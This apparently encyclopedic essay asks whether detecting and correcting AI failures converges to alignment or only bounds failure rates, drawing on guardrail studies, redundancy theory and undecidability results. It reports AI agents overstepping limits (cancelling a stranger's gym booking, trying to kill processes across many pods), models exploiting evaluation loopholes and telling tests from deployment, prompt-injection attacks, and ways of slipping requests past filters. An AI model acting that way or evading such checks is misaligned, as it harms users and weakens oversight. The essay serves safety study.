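# Detection versus prevention in AI alignment: whether catching and correcting failures converges to alignment or only bounds their frequency

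## Detection, prevention and four meanings of convergence

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act as the people who design and use them intend. Developers can watch a system for failures and correct them, or they can try to build a system that does not fail. Companies that deploy AI commonly do some of both. It is an open question whether continued correction can eventually make a flawed system aligned or can only make its failures rarer.

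An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands or booking appointments. Suppose an agent makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, and in 1 out of 10,000 it proposes something its users did not intend. That makes 100 bad proposals a day. Its operator adds a detector that catches and blocks 99% of them. The agent still makes 100 bad proposals a day, and one gets through each day for as long as the agent runs, or about 3,650 in ten years.

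The operator has cut the failures that reach the world by a factor of 100 without changing the agent. People who work on alignment would disagree about whether that system is aligned, partly because they mean different things by "system" and "aligned".

### Failures and the responses to them

A *failure* is an action or output that departs from what the system's designers or users intended, whether or not harm follows. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, discuss a case that ABC News reported from Australia. A man asked an agent whether it could move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a place, and it removed the person at the front of the queue, which moved its user from fourth to third. This was a failure because he had not asked for it, and it would have been one even if the stranger had planned to skip the class.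 Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives a good reason for keeping harm out of the definition. If people infer misalignment from bad outcomes, they can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" after the fact and explain it as misalignment. The intention therefore has to be established before the action.

A *detector* flags failures, and its *miss rate* is the share it does not flag. The AI company Anthropic runs one inside its coding agent, Claude Code, where a second model, the classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands and decides whether each command may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on ordinary traffic. Human reviewers are detectors too. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude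 Code* (2026), a research vendor slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The 99% in the invented case is therefore generous, since a miss rate of 17% would let 17 failures a day through.

*Output correction* means blocking, replacing or undoing a flagged output without changing the system that produced it. When the Claude Code classifier blocks a command, the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer path, but the model's parameters do not change. Output correction can fail if it comes too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation would not undo it. The gym user immediately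 asked his agent to reverse what it had done, but it could not restore the cancelled booking.

*Repair* changes the system itself after someone has caught a failure. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) treats as the standard case of correcting behaviour. People rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training adjusts the first model's parameters towards outputs that score well. A repair targets the *fault*, a persistent internal cause of failures on some inputs. The term comes from the engineering of dependable computers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant as long as it causes no error. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) applies this scheme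 to trained models, whose insufficiencies show only on certain triggering inputs, so a model can contain a fault for years without failing.

*Prevention* means building a system that does not produce the failure. Lu and Bengio's example is Scientist AI, a design whose central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability of events and the likely consequences of actions. Training rewards the Predictor for fitting the evidence, never for the effects its predictions have on the world. Its designers reason that a predictor trained this way has no incentive to manipulate anyone, so nobody has to catch it manipulating.

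### Where the system ends

Scientist AI also shows how easily detection and prevention can overlap. In the design that Lu and Bengio describe, the Predictor is a product of prevention but works as a detector. It serves as a guardrail for a separate agent, forecasting the consequences of proposed actions so that the surrounding software can block the risky ones.

Anthropic's own wording blurs detection and prevention in the same way. It lists, among incidents that auto mode "prevented", a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of software containers) and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors' worth of training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. This was a failure caught by a detector if the system is the model alone, but no failure took place if the system also includes the classifier.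 Both descriptions are correct. Lu and Bengio make the general point that the boundary is relative, and that a model with its guardrails can become the component under scrutiny at the next level up. Avižienis and colleagues had made the same point about repair, which counts as fault tolerance if the system includes the people who do the repairing.

Some writers conclude that safety is a property of the whole system. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) accepts that a language model's range of possible outputs is unsafe and proposes putting a deterministic layer of control around the model. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on an older tradition in which engineers look for hazards in the whole system before its components. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts the search for one extremely dependable technique with defence in depth, which layers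 several imperfect ones. It prefers defence in depth because no single technique guarantees enough safety.

These are sound reasons to build the layers, but the original question remains because redrawing the system's boundary only relabels the 99 blocked proposals and does not stop the one that gets out. We can also ask what the model would do without the detector only if we draw the boundary around the model itself.

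### Four grades of convergence

"Converges to alignment" can mean at least four things. Let $p_t$ be the probability that decision number $t$ ends in a failure that gets past every correction.

- **Bounded rate**: $p_t \le \varepsilon$ for every $t$, where $\varepsilon$ is some fixed level above zero. The level has to be low enough to be worth having, since $\varepsilon = 1$ would admit anything.
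- **Vanishing rate**: $p_t \to 0$ as $t$ grows. Failures per decision tend to zero, though their total may still grow without limit.
- **Finite total**: $\sum_t p_t < \infty$. The number of failures to expect over the system's whole life is finite, however long that life is. By a standard result in probability, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the failures then almost surely stop at some point, although nobody watching can tell which one was the last.
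- **Aligned disposition**: the system would act as intended in every relevant situation, even with the detector removed.

In theory, the operator of the invented agent can achieve convergence in any of the first three senses without changing the agent, by improving the detector on the right schedule. If the miss rate stays at 1%, the failure rate is bounded but does not vanish. If engineers improve the detector so that its miss rate on day $d$ is 1% divided by $d$, expected failures per day are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These tend to zero, but their sum grows without limit, like the logarithm of the number of days. If engineers instead halve the miss rate every day, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2.

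| Miss rate on day *d* | Expected failures by day 1 | By day 100 | By day 10,000 | Failures per day with the detector off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1% divided by *d* | 1 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 100 |
| 1%, halved every day | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Any, with an aligned agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column distinguishes a finite total of failures from an aligned disposition. If the detector's miss rate halves every day, the total is finite, but the agent still proposes 100 bad actions a day, all of which would go through if somebody switched the detector off. A dormant fault makes the difference even clearer. An agent that would send out its user's passwords on reading one particular sentence has a lifetime total of zero failures if nobody ever writes that sentence, but it does not have an aligned disposition. The first three grades count failures over the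 decisions a system actually meets, while the fourth covers every situation it could meet, so no run of good days can establish the fourth by itself.

Every real deployment ends, so every failure total is literally finite. The grades describe how failures grow with use, which an operator planning to run more agents for longer needs to know. In ordinary engineering, the lowest grade is often enough. Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Control engineers can be stricter. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reports that safety in their field often means stability, where every state of the system is guaranteed to converge to a desired value.

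### What alignment is a property of

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that "aligned" describes a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what they want to align and to what. Some researchers want to align measurable behaviour on tasks, and by that standard the detector has made the invented system a hundred times better. Researchers who worry about AI systems taking control from people want to align whatever a very capable system optimises for, which the detector has not changed.

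The second group treats alignment as a disposition of the model. On this view, correcting outputs cannot produce alignment, because it leaves the model unchanged. Only repair or prevention could, and "converge" has to mean the fourth grade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, takes a strong version of this view and calls for a halt to AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem. Großmann quotes this call and reads it as treating alignment as something that can be solved once and for all.

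This position is hard to apply because people can only infer a disposition from a finite number of actions, and that inference has become less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. An operator could switch the detector off in a test, see no failures for a month, and still know little about what the agent would do outside the test. In principle, the position sets the right standard for the word "aligned", but it offers no direct way to check that a system meets it.

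Chai's *Alignment as Institutional Design* compares training on human judgments to keeping order in a city without property rights, where every transaction needs a policeman. Chai proposes instead to arrange a model's internal parts so that good behaviour is the most advantageous course for each of them. Modules for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation would compete for computing resources. If a fabricated answer contradicted the knowledge module's records, the modules that produced it would lose part of their share. The paper offers this design as an illustration, without measurements. Chai does not expect any such design to be correct, and so advises designing "for correctability, not for correctness."

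Chai defines a correctable system by three properties. Overseers can see and interpret its current state, drift towards misalignment produces signals they can detect, and the system moves the way they intend when they adjust it. By this standard, the invented agent's daily failure is tolerable as long as the operator can detect it and act on it. Convergence is no longer the goal. Chai states that the framework does not guarantee that a system settles where people want it to, and that human oversight is permanent. The weak point is the requirement that drift produce signals, because an overseer cannot distinguish a system that drifts silently from one that is not drifting. Chai calls silent drift worse than misalignment from the start, but listing detectable drift as a requirement does not make drift detectable. A system can also settle into a stable but useless state, such as giving bland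 answers to everything, without setting off any alarm.

Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that there is no finished state. People's values conflict and change, partly because of the AI systems they use, so the target changes too. Even with a fixed target, no general method can guarantee that a complex system meets it in open-ended use, and models that each met it could still do harm together. On this account, safety is a continuing activity, and reaching any of the four grades does not complete it. The invented agent illustrates almost exactly one of Großmann's arguments, that a tiny failure rate multiplied by millions of uses yields many failures, and that a failure that spreads by replication counts as more than one.

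This goes too far in one respect. Großmann also rightly insists that people judge misalignment against a target fixed in advance. If they fix the target for even a year, they can count that year's failures and ask whether the rate is falling. The answer is provisional if the target later moves, but the question is still meaningful. The verification results Großmann relies on are also worst-case results, and Großmann grants that narrow objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. An operator who accepts that safety is never finished still needs to measure whether the work is succeeding, and the failure rate is the obvious measure.

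### Four assumptions behind the round numbers

How far correction can get depends on four things that the invented case takes for granted.

It assumes that the missed 1% is a random sample of all failures. If the misses are all of one kind, catching more of the other kinds does not reduce them. Real misses do cluster. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. Computability theory also limits what any detector can decide in general.

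The case also gives the operator no use for the 99 failures caught each day. Retraining on them would reduce the 100 daily failures only if it removed the fault that produced them. If retraining only stopped the model from failing on those examples, or only removed the features the detector used to recognise them, the fault would remain.

Counting failures per day assumes that the damage from each failure is bearable and that another day follows. The loss from the gym booking was small, but even so the agent could not reverse it. A ten-year average is the wrong measure for a failure that destroys something irreplaceable or the means of correction.

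Finally, both starting figures, 1 in 10,000 and 99%, hold only under the conditions in which they were measured. New tasks can trigger dormant faults, and detectors' performance changes too. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

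## Blocking bad outputs without changing the system

Suppose the operator of the invented agent relies on output correction alone and never improves the detector.

### The residual failure rate

Let $q$ be the proposal rate, the probability that a decision produces a bad proposal, and let $m$ be the detector's miss rate. Each decision then has probability $qm$ of producing a failure that gets past the detector. In the invented case this is 1/10,000 times 1/100, or one decision in a million, which gives the one failure a day.

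Correction can also introduce failures. After a correct block, the agent tries something else, and that attempt may be a failure that gets through. Call the probability of this $h$. The detector also raises false alarms, which block actions the user wanted. Most cost only a delay, but a block halfway through moving a set of files can leave the user with some files in each place. Let $f$ be the share of good proposals that the detector flags, and $g$ the share of those false alarms that end in a failure. The residual failure rate is then

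$$r = qm + q(1-m)h + (1-q)fg.$$

This formula has no time term, so if the agent, the detector and the mix of tasks stay the same, the failure rate is the same on day 3,000 as on day 1. Output correction alone therefore bounds the rate without driving it to zero. If decisions are independent, $r$ is one in a million and the agent makes a million decisions a day, the operator has a 37% chance of a day without failures and less than a 0.1% chance of a week without them.

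The value of $h$ depends heavily on how the agent responds to a refusal. Suppose it responds to every block with another bad proposal, and the detector has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. With three retries allowed, about 3.9% of the failures get through, or four a day instead of one. With unlimited retries, all 100 eventually get through, so the detector only delays them. An operator can avoid this by capping retries or stopping the agent after repeated blocks.

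### False alarms and human review

Of the agent's 1,000,000 daily decisions, 999,900 are good and 100 are bad. A detector that is right 99% of the time on both kinds flags 99 of the bad decisions and about 10,000 of the good ones. Because bad decisions are so rare, fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% before half the flags were correct. Even the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reported for its Claude Code classifier would produce about 4,000 false flags a day on this traffic.

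If the operator automatically blocks every flagged action, and 1 in 1,000 false alarms leads to a failure, the blocking causes ten failures a day, ten times as many as the detector misses.

The operator could instead ask people to check the flags. At a minute per flag, a day's flags would take about 168 hours to check, which is a full day's work for 21 people. A reviewer who mistakes a real failure for a false alarm releases it, so reviewers' mistakes add to the miss rate. Reviewers who recognise 90% of the 99 failures the detector catches each day would release about ten, making eleven with the one the detector misses. If they recognised only 13.6%, the share that testers caught in Anthropic's study, they would release about 86 of the 99.

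Reviewers would probably do better than that, since they know that a detector has already objected. But they would also see about 100 false alarms for every real failure, which does little to keep them vigilant. Human review reduces wrongful blocks, but whether it is worth having depends on how many real failures the reviewers let through.

### A guardrail for computer-use agents

In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured several of these quantities on computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They collected 558 recorded runs, and annotators judged 2,264 actions, of which 1,000 departed from what the user wanted. Many of these came from security tests in which an attacker had planted instructions on a web page. Agents' own harmful mistakes are rarer, so the researchers also inserted plausible ones into good runs.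 In one, the agent extracts the subtitles from a video as asked and then deletes the video.

The guardrail DeAction uses a language model to check each of an agent's actions before it runs. A quick check approves actions that are clearly part of the task. Every other action goes to a longer analysis, which looks for planted instructions, predicts the action's consequences and compares them with the user's goal. If the analysis flags the action, the agent receives an explanation and tries again, up to three times.

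| Type of bad action | Number in the benchmark | Share DeAction caught |
|---|---|---|
| Following planted instructions | 562 | 90% |
| Harmful mistake by the agent | 210 | 74% |
| Harmless but irrelevant to the task | 228 | 68% |

Planted instructions are visible on the screen, but an agent's own mistakes can look like ordinary work, which makes them harder to catch. The overall miss rate therefore depends on the mix of failures, and a rate measured mainly on attacks would be too low for an agent that fails mostly through its own mistakes.

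The benchmark also contains far more bad actions than normal use would, at 44% of the total. With the model GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction caught 76.8% of the bad actions, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were bad, so it must have flagged about 7% of the good ones. That rate is tolerable when bad actions are so common, but on the invented agent's traffic the same detector would raise about 68,000 false flags a day and 77 true ones. InferAct, an older method that the researchers adapted, caught 96% of the bad actions when run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it also flagged about four in five of the good ones.

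Ning and colleagues then attached DeAction to working agents and gave them 50 tasks with planted instructions. They chose these tasks because the attacks in them had been the most successful in earlier tests.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without DeAction | With DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 6% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% | 4% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% | 2% |

The explanations helped the agents recover. Under attack, Claude completed 76% of its users' tasks, up from 44%. Across all the live tests, 78% of flagged actions ended in a revision that the guardrail accepted, although this figure includes any bad revisions it failed to recognise. On tasks without attacks, DeAction changed the agents' success rates by between −2.2 and +4.7 percentage points. This comparison is rough because the undefended scores came from a public leaderboard. Two guardrails that flagged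 actions more readily lowered OpenCUA's success rate from 39.0% to about 36.5%, the kind of loss described by the false-alarm term in the formula.

DeAction greatly reduced the rate of successful attacks, but between one and three of the 50 still succeeded against each agent. The attacks came from a benchmark older than DeAction, so none were written to get past it. If DeAction were switched off, Claude's attack success rate would return to 60%.

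### Adding more detectors

Adding a second detector reduces misses only if the operator blocks an action when either detector flags it. DeAction blocks an action only if both its quick check and its longer analysis flag it. In a test on a quarter of the labelled actions, the quick check alone caught 86.7% of the bad ones, the longer analysis alone caught 75.1%, and the two together also caught 75.1%. Including the quick check saved nearly two seconds per action but caught no additional bad actions.

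Under this rule, two independent detectors that each miss 1% of failures together miss 0.01%. They would then let through one of the invented agent's failures every hundred days. A third such detector would reduce this to about one every 27 years.

Now suppose that 2% of failures are of a hard kind that each detector misses half the time, and that every detector catches all the rest. Each detector still misses 1% of failures, so testing them separately reveals nothing unusual. But two detectors both miss a hard failure a quarter of the time, so together they miss 0.5% of all failures, or 0.5 a day. That is fifty times the rate that independence predicts. Eight such detectors would be needed to bring the rate below 0.01 a day. If their false alarms were independent, those eight would also flag about 77,000 good actions a day.

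The model behind this example comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, who studied the practice of running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. Applied to detectors, it assigns each failure $x$ a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the probability that a detector drawn at random from those people might build would miss it. The average difficulty over all failures is the ordinary miss rate $m$. Two detectors drawn separately both miss $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so over all failures

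$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = m^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

In the example, $m^2$ is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0049, which add up to the 0.5%. The variance is zero only if all failures are equally hard to catch. Two teams working in isolation can therefore still produce detectors with correlated misses, because some failures are harder to catch than others.

Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs. They assumed a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, because nobody had measured one. With that spread, a vote among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold. They also showed that adding programs to a majority vote can do harm. On an input that defeats 60% of programs, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong.

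The model assumes both detectors come from the same population, but an operator could instead pair a detector that reads the agent's actions with one that examines its internal activity. The joint miss rate can fall below $m^2$ if failures that are hard for one detector are easy for the other, though it is difficult to show that they are.

### Evidence that errors coincide

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first test designed to measure independence directly. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly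 tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases, but they did so on 1,255. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Roughly half the faults involved more than one program. For example, several programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle they form, which can be 0 or 180 degrees, and forgot one of the two possibilities. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so having studied at the same university does not explain the result.

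Knight and Leveson were careful not to conclude that redundancy is useless, since they had tested only one small application, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience. Their result does show that an operator cannot calculate a system's reliability by multiplying the failure rates of its parts. Debugging may add to the problem. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines whether testing makes programs less diverse while improving each one. Two detectors tuned on the same known failures would run the same risk.

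Language models share errors as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more than others did, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two detectors with more accurate ones may therefore make their errors less independent.

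Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others, which is close to what a detector does. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they made the same mistake.

A smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed on 6 of 46 difficult science questions, and that they were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

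How often two models agree when both are wrong is an imperfect guide to how well they would work as a pair of detectors. The pair fails whenever both miss, and this measure doesn't show how often that happens. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer by taking all pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong and measuring the share in which both are wrong in the same way.

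*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that all 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors were independent and each model were right only half the time, all 15 would be wrong on about 0.003% of the questions. A majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed on a question tended to choose the same wrong answer.

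The result is less discouraging for detection than for voting. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but someone taking a vote among the models cannot know which one to believe. An operator who blocks an output whenever any model flags it does not need to know, but will get more false alarms.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The best theoretical argument for redundancy comes from early computing. Early computers used thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could malfunction. In *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine could be more reliable than its parts.

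His basic part takes three inputs and outputs whatever at least two of them carry, but errs with probability $\varepsilon$ each time. Take three copies of a circuit, each wrong with probability $\eta$, and feed their outputs into this part. At least two copies are wrong with probability $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$. The final output is wrong if the copies outvote the truth and the part works, or if the copies are right and the part errs. The new error probability is therefore

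$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

If a designer repeats the step with $\varepsilon$ below 1/6, the error rate settles, near $\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Parts that err 8% of the time give a machine that errs about 10% of the time, however long the computation runs. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/6 or more, the error rate climbs to one half, which makes the output no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann's rigorous version, which works for any circuit without loops, needed $\varepsilon$ below 0.73%. It was also impractical because it roughly tripled the number of parts with each step of the computation.

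In this construction, the error can never fall below $\varepsilon$, because a single part produces the final output. Von Neumann avoided this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of $N$ wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do, and extra parts bring the wires in each bundle closer to agreement. As long as each part errs less than 1.07% of the time, a large enough bundle makes the error arbitrarily small. With parts that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in about 3 out of 10 billion.

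An agent's command either runs or does not, so one final component has to combine the verdicts of many detectors into a single decision. The system can be no more reliable than that component. This is a minor concern for an operator, because code that combines a few verdicts can be short enough to check completely.

The assumption of independence is a bigger obstacle. Von Neumann assumed that each part errs with the same probability regardless of the machine's state or what the other parts are doing, and he acknowledged that this was unrealistic. He had to shuffle the wires within each bundle to keep their errors from becoming correlated. Shuffling cannot make detectors independent if they miss the same failure because they learned from similar data. For example, ten thousand copies of a deterministic classifier miss exactly the same failures as one copy.

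### Which grade redundancy can reach

Von Neumann's parts err at the same rate for as long as the machine runs, and the machine stays reliable only because the correction never stops. Gács (1986), later working on the same problem, makes the general point that information stored in such a machine decays unless something actively maintains it.

A fixed number of independent detectors bounds the failure rate, and the operator can lower that bound by adding more. If the operator keeps adding detectors as decisions accumulate, the total number of failures can in theory stay finite. For example, suppose each detector independently misses 1% of failures, and the operator adds one every time the number of decisions so far grows tenfold. The chance that a failure gets through on decision $t$ then shrinks roughly as $1/t^2$, and the sum of these chances is finite. This doesn't align the agent's disposition,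 because the detectors leave the agent unchanged.

The total number of missed failures can be finite even if the detectors' misses are correlated. In the Eckhardt and Lee model, $k$ detectors all miss a failure with probability $E[\theta^k]$. As $k$ grows, this falls towards the share of failures with $\theta = 1$, which every available detector misses. The hard failures in the earlier example had $\theta = 1/2$, so enough detectors would eventually catch them, if the operator could tolerate the false alarms. But if 0.1% of the agent's failures escaped every detector, one would get through every ten days no matter how many detectors the operator added.

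McCann asserts in *The Two Boundaries* (2026) that layered defences always have such a floor, and that each new layer takes more resources and removes less risk. He argues from a theorem about what any program can decide about other programs, and offers no measurements.

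## Whether a perfect detector is possible

A perfect detector would block every failure and pass everything else. An operator who had one would release no failures, even if the agent kept proposing a hundred a day. McCann and others doubt that such a detector can exist, because there is no general method for answering some questions about programs. The mathematics behind this argument is sound, but people often conclude more from it than it supports. The argument could bear on any of three different questions: how often failures get past a detector, whether anyone can certify in advance that none will, and what the agent is disposed to do. Most of the results below concern certification.

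### Questions that no program can answer

A yes-or-no question about pieces of text is *decidable* if some program stops and answers it correctly for every text. "Does this text contain the word *password*?" is decidable because a program can scan the whole text. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that the halting problem, "Will this program ever stop running?", is undecidable.

The proof starts by assuming that a program D can always predict whether a program stops when it receives its own code as input. Somebody could then write a program G that runs D on whatever code it receives, loops forever if D predicts stopping, and stops if D predicts looping. Given its own code, G does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G. Running a program doesn't always settle the question either, because one that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

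Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no program can read arbitrary code and always determine correctly whether it has that behaviour. Rice's version concerns the results programs return. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version for the actions programs perform, because a script can do harm without returning a result.

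For any program M, one can write a script that silently runs M and then deletes the user's backups if and only if M stops. A detector that could determine, for every script, whether it would ever delete the backups would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a script of this kind that anyone can read. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no such number exists. No exception is known below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the script would run harmlessly for a very long time, but proving it safe would prove the conjecture.

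### From undecidable questions to imperfect guards

Amer and colleagues work out exactly when a perfect detector exists. They define a *policy* as a set of forbidden outputs, fixed in advance, and a *guard* as a program that reads a prompt and a model's output and always either blocks or passes the output. They assume that the model can produce every finite string of text, given some prompt and some sequence of random choices. A perfect guard, one with no misses and no false alarms, then exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

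If a policy is decidable, the program that decides it can serve as a perfect guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, a program can use it to decide whether any given string is forbidden. The program runs the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until the model produces the string. This search always ends because the model can produce every string. The program then gives the string and its prompt to the guard, whose verdict is correct by assumption. An undecidable policy therefore cannot have a perfect guard.

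A guard for an undecidable policy also makes infinitely many errors. If it were wrong about only finitely many strings, a programmer could add a list of those exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. A guard that makes only one kind of error, either blocking permitted outputs or letting forbidden ones through, must therefore make that error on infinitely many outputs.

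Using a better guard, such as a language model that judges outputs, doesn't help, because it is still a program. Randomness doesn't help either. Amer and colleagues show that any guard that makes random choices but always reaches a verdict is wrong at least half the time on some output.

Whether a policy is decidable depends on what it bans. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on scripts that would ever delete the backups is not. A ban on false statements is also undecidable if it has to cover all of arithmetic, though a program can separate true from false statements about addition alone. Amer and colleagues also consider a ban on messages that lead their recipient to do harm. They prove it undecidable for a recipient who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No person can do that, and Amer and colleagues note that the result is not a theorem about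 persuasion.

The assumption of a fixed policy makes the detector's task easier. People who use an agent rarely have a complete set of forbidden outputs in mind, so a real detector also has to cope with an unclear target. Deployed systems, however, violate the assumption that the model can produce every string.

### Length limits and time limits

Every deployed model has a maximum output length, so it has a finite number of possible outputs, and a table listing all the forbidden ones would be a perfect guard. Amer and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that no general method can construct the right table from the length limit when the policy is undecidable.

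The table would also be enormous. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments it builds text from, has about 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible outputs of 1,000 tokens. The proof that a perfect guard is impossible doesn't apply when output length is limited, but the limit doesn't provide a way to build one.

A time limit similarly makes the question decidable. An operator can find out whether a script will delete the backups within an hour by running it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and also be much faster than this on every program. The proof adapts the argument about G. A programmer writes a script that runs the checker on the script's own code, then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if it is "unsafe". The verdict is therefore wrong whenever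 the checker finishes early enough for the script to act within the hour.

In a simulation, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against scripts written to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each script for the full time was always right. Each of the seven quicker checkers was wrong about the script written to defeat it at every time limit. These seven included one that ran the script for half the time and one that searched its text for the forbidden command.

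Detection is also limited when the detector uses less computation than the agent it guards. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some models no fast filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve, so that the model has time to solve it but the filter does not. They prove a similar result for output filters in settings where judging harm is itself difficult.

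Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. Their result rules out a low-compute filter that is guaranteed to work for every model, but it is a poor guide to how often filters fail on the models companies deploy. They also object that if a guardrail such as Scientist AI has to be as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. One answer is that Lu and Bengio's Predictor only forecasts, so an operator who wants something done still needs a system that acts.

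### Infinitely many errors and the failure rate

The theorem's infinitely many errors can still amount to a low failure rate, because a model may almost never produce the strings that a guard gets wrong. Amer and colleagues show that a guard can block every forbidden output while keeping the rate of false alarms arbitrarily low. Some finite set of outputs covers, say, 99.9% of what the model produces in normal use. A guard that passes only the permitted members of this set misses no forbidden output and wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. For an undecidable policy there is again no general method for building this guard, because someone has to determine which members of the set are permitted. But the guard exists, so undecidability alone does not keep the error rate above some minimum.

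McCann's claim that layered defences always have a floor therefore needs support other than undecidability. Undecidability is compatible with a miss rate of 1%, one in a trillion, or zero on all the failures an agent ever proposes. The rate could stay bounded or fall towards zero, and the total number of misses could be finite. Only measurement can show whether some share of an agent's failures escapes every available detector.

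Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million simple random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of those that could be classified performed the forbidden action at some point. Among the longest programs, watching for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and watching for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Watching for 128 steps missed none at any length. Random programs seldom delay their violations for long. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that these figures don't carry over to code written by an agent, but they illustrate how a problem with no general solution can be easy in most cases.

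An average over ordinary use is a poor guide if somebody is looking for the exceptions. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a given use comes from an adversary, $\sigma$ the probability that the adversary then obtains a forbidden output that the guard passes, and $\lambda$ the least loss such an output causes. If no use has a negative loss, Amer and colleagues observe that

$$\text{expected loss per use} \ge \alpha\sigma\lambda.$$

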